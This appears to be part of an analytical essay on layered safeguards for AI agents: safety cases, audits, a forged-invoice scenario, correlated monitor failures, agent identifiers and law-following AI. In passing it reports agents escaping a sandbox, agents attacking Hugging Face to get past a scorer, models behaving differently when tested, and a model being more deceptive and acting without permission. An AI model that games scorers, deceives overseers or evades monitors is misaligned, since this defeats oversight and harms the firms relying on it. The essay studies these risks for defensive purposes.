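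OpenAI wrote in November that it had introduced safety cases, and outsiders are now testing some of the claims these cases need. Apollo Research will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert safeguards, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Mowshowitz reports that six people will work on this at OpenAI for four months. If Apollo learns something only from an employee and cannot confirm it independently, it needs a formal statement from OpenAI before it can publish the finding. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

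### Why would a company keep its safeguards on?

Leaving aside the accidents that a safeguard prevents, a company that cares only about money will keep it on if

*C* < *d* × *S*,

where *C* is the cost of the safeguard, *d* the chance that someone discovers its absence, and *S* what the company would then lose in fines, damages and customers. In a made-up example, monitoring costs $2 million a year, discovery would cost $20 million, and the chance of discovery is 5%. The expected loss is only $1 million, so the company switches the monitoring off. An audit that raises the chance to 30% raises the expected loss to $6 million, although the fine has not changed. Penalties and reputation therefore depend on audits, or on some other way for outsiders to find out.

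AI companies' possible legal losses have grown since the summer. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled people about its safety. If the second allegation succeeds, companies that break their published commitments will risk legal action as well as embarrassment. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. Such an order would cost OpenAI far more than the $1 million per violation that California's frontier law allows.

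Reputation works only when customers have information to judge by. Kolt, who helped lead a team that collected public information on 67 AI agents, reported in March 2025 that fewer than 20% of the agents' developers had disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% had reported an outside safety evaluation. A customer choosing a purchasing agent then usually had no such disclosures to compare, though these figures predate the incidents of 2026 and may have improved.

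Incentives can also apply to individuals. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the senior leader of a training run is responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. That could make the leader more careful, but it could also make them reluctant to call something an incident, so someone else has to decide what counts as one.

Penalties would probably not have changed the decision in June to let the ExploitGym evaluation run, because the staff who advised it did not realise how serious the situation was. The decision might have been different if staff had shared an expectation that anyone who is unsure can stop a run without justifying the lost time. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn and argued that people need to look deeper than rules and laws, writing, "We need to talk about culture"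 (quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*).

A company that adopts a safeguard its competitors skip puts itself at a disadvantage. OpenAI has proposed shared standards that would require all developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing agreed levels of capability. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not specified the capability level at which it would apply or how a developer would pass it. Until someone settles those details, the proposal does little to remove the advantage of skipping a safeguard.

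### One forged invoice

Suppose a fraudster emails the firm an invoice in a real supplier's name, with a note that the supplier's bank details have changed. The agent treats the note as genuine and tries to pay the new account. The monitor blocks the payment because the account is not on the approved list, which the agent cannot edit. So the agent asks an employee to update the supplier's details, as a helpful assistant would.

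At this point the technical constraints can't protect the firm any further, because the employee has permission to change the list and the request looks routine. The firm now relies on a norm among accountants, who phone the supplier on a number they already have before they change any bank details. If the employee skips the call because the request came from the firm's own agent, the next payment will go to the fraudster even though no technical rule was broken.

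The company that sold the agent has promised in its contract to keep logs the agent cannot alter and to warn customers of new attacks within 48 hours. The logs show which email started the request and who approved the change. The warning doesn't help this firm, but it may reach the fraudster's next target in time. The seller chose to make these commitments, although the contract makes them enforceable.

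The law determines who bears the loss if the firm, the seller and the bank all blame each other. It also makes the fraud a crime, but that won't return the money if nobody can find the fraudster. The law may have been most useful months earlier, if the firm set up the supplier list and the seller protected the logs because they could be held liable.

Some harms would go unnoticed despite all of these safeguards. For example, the agent might pay large suppliers promptly and small ones late because the large ones send more reminders. Each payment would be permitted and correct, so only someone who reviewed a few months of payments with fairness in mind would notice the pattern.

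### Why layers do not simply multiply

Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards gives their combined failure rate only if they fail independently. Suppose someone makes 10,000 harmful attempts on the purchasing agent. The sandbox lets 1% of them through, and the monitor misses 17%, like the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode. Then 100 attempts get past the sandbox and, if the failures are independent, 17 of those also get past the monitor.

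But the monitor's average miss rate is the wrong number to use. What matters is how often the monitor misses the attempts that the sandbox has let through:

P(both fail) = P(sandbox fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the sandbox has failed).

If the monitor misses 80% of those attempts, 80 in 10,000 get past both safeguards, nearly five times as many. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 16% to about 55%.

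The monitor's overall miss rate could still be 17% in this case. It would miss 80 of the 100 attempts that get past the sandbox and about 1,620 of the 9,900 that the sandbox stops, or 1,700 in total. A company that tests each safeguard separately can conclude only that between 0 and 100 of the 10,000 attempts would get past both. To narrow that range, it has to test the monitor on attempts that the sandbox permits.

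The monitor could plausibly miss a large share of those attempts because they tend to look ordinary. A fraudulent payment sent to an approved account through the approved bank connection resembles hundreds of legitimate ones. Two safeguards can also rely on the same component, as OpenAI's sandbox and outer network controls did in July. But a firm could design its monitor specifically for the fraud that its sandbox cannot stop, and then fewer than 17 attempts might remain.

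Laws, commitments and norms mostly affect whether the filters in this calculation are switched on, rather than acting as additional filters. Suppose employees turn the sandbox off in 2% of sessions, and the harmful attempts are spread evenly over all sessions. The number of attempts that no sandbox stops rises from 100 to 298. A monitor that misses 17% of these lets about 51 through. If employees also turn off the monitor in the same sessions, about 217 get through, and even a perfect monitor in all the other sessions would leave 200. For this firm, an audit or a workplace norm that stopped people from switching off safeguards would prevent more harm than a better monitor.

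### Identifiers, status displays and law-following agents

Services Australia might never have known whose agent had been in its Medicare portal if OpenAI had not told it. Kolt describes proposals to give agents identifiers that users, auditors and other affected people can check to trace an action to a particular agent and the person or organisation behind it.

Blycha and colleagues propose a more ambitious system, in which an independent registry would tie each agent to a legal person and software would check the applicable legal rules as the agent acts. They note that current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly gave it authority. Under their proposal, a supplier that received an order from the purchasing agent could confirm that the firm had authorised it to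 buy. Revoking the registration would end the agent's authority.

An identifier helps only if the agent presents it, and an agent that has escaped its sandbox may not. Websites could refuse unidentified agents, but they would have to tell agents from people, perhaps by making people identify themselves too. A registry that linked every agent's actions to a named person could also become a detailed record of what people buy, read and ask about. Identifiers that worked like car number plates would be less intrusive, because everyone could see them but only certain authorities could trace them to an owner.

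Registration would cost small developers proportionally more, because a large company can spread the legal and technical work over millions of users. Volunteers who give away agent software may have nobody who can accept legal responsibility for it. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that some participants will stay outside their system and that no one has tested it empirically.

Another proposal is to show users whether the sandbox is working. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 22 agent systems. Many showed users that the agent was running in a sandbox, but few showed the sandbox's condition, such as its age or any sign that activity had leaked out. Feng and colleagues want regulators to make showing the condition a priority because developers have little commercial reason to do it voluntarily. A legal duty to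 show it would also force developers to find ways to measure it.

This requires much less surveillance, since the information can stay on the user's machine, though a small developer would still have to build or buy the leak detection. But nobody knows which measurements to use, and Feng and colleagues warn that bad ones could lead users to believe a broken sandbox is working. OpenAI did not detect its agents' second route to the internet on 8 July, so a status display based on what the company knew would presumably have shown no problem. Users who approve most permission prompts by reflex may also ignore a warning on the display.

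Law-following AI would put the constraint inside the model. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that developers design agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users would benefit. If a manager told the purchasing agent to disguise a bribe as a consulting fee, the agent would refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that without such a duty, customers will want "AI henchmen" that obey regardless of the law.

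O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving AI agents legal duties without the rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado thinks existing law could accommodate this. Spanish investment funds and British unit trusts are not legal persons, but they have assets of their own, and a court or regulator can order payment from those assets. An agent with a similar fund could compensate its victims directly. However, someone would have to provide the money, which is easier for a large developer than a small one. O'Keefe and colleagues also favour certifying agents before high-risk uses, but accept that full approval would be too burdensome in many cases.

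Hernandez Delgado's main doubt is technical. Models can recognise tests and behave differently in them, so an agent might seem law-abiding until supervision weakened. Developers also have to choose between the letter and the spirit of the law. An agent that follows only the letter will look for actions that satisfy the law's wording but defeat its purpose, much as the purchasing agent could split an invoice to avoid an approval limit. An agent that follows the spirit has to make moral and social judgements, and the proposal was supposed to avoid the difficulty of teaching a model to make them. Law-following agents would therefore still need monitors.

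Identifiers seem most useful for payments and other dealings between organisations, where both sides already must identify themselves. The loss of privacy is much harder to justify for someone whose agent only reads the news.

### Do constraints only supplement alignment?

Alignment means giving models acceptable aims. On one view, every other safeguard is a supplement to it, because a useful agent needs enough access to do harm and a sufficiently capable one will keep finding gaps. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found new flaws after OpenAI had fixed the old ones. Those flaws would have mattered much less if the agents had not been trying so hard to get past the scorer.

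OpenAI's practice partly supports this view. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes alignment, security and monitoring as safeguards meant to reinforce one another. In November, OpenAI said it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when a model's alignment is less certain, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains access to real work.

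Developers cannot yet establish alignment well enough to rely on it, and newer models are not always better aligned. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests. It was more deceptive about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission, according to OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted by Mowshowitz. OpenAI learned this by testing the model before release, and a company can run such tests safely only if it can contain the model during them.

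An agent with good aims can also be wrong. A well-meaning purchasing agent could believe the forged invoice, just as an honest employee could. The approved list would stop the payment without anyone having to know what the model intended.

Alignment matters more when an agent has more access. If a firm lets its agent pay only a fixed list of suppliers up to a fixed amount, its safety case can rest mostly on those limits, and weak evidence about the model's aims does little to undermine it. If the firm also lets the agent choose suppliers, negotiate prices and sign contracts, the limits are no longer enough, and the safety case also needs evidence about the model's aims. By Singh and colleagues' rule, the whole case is then no stronger than that evidence.
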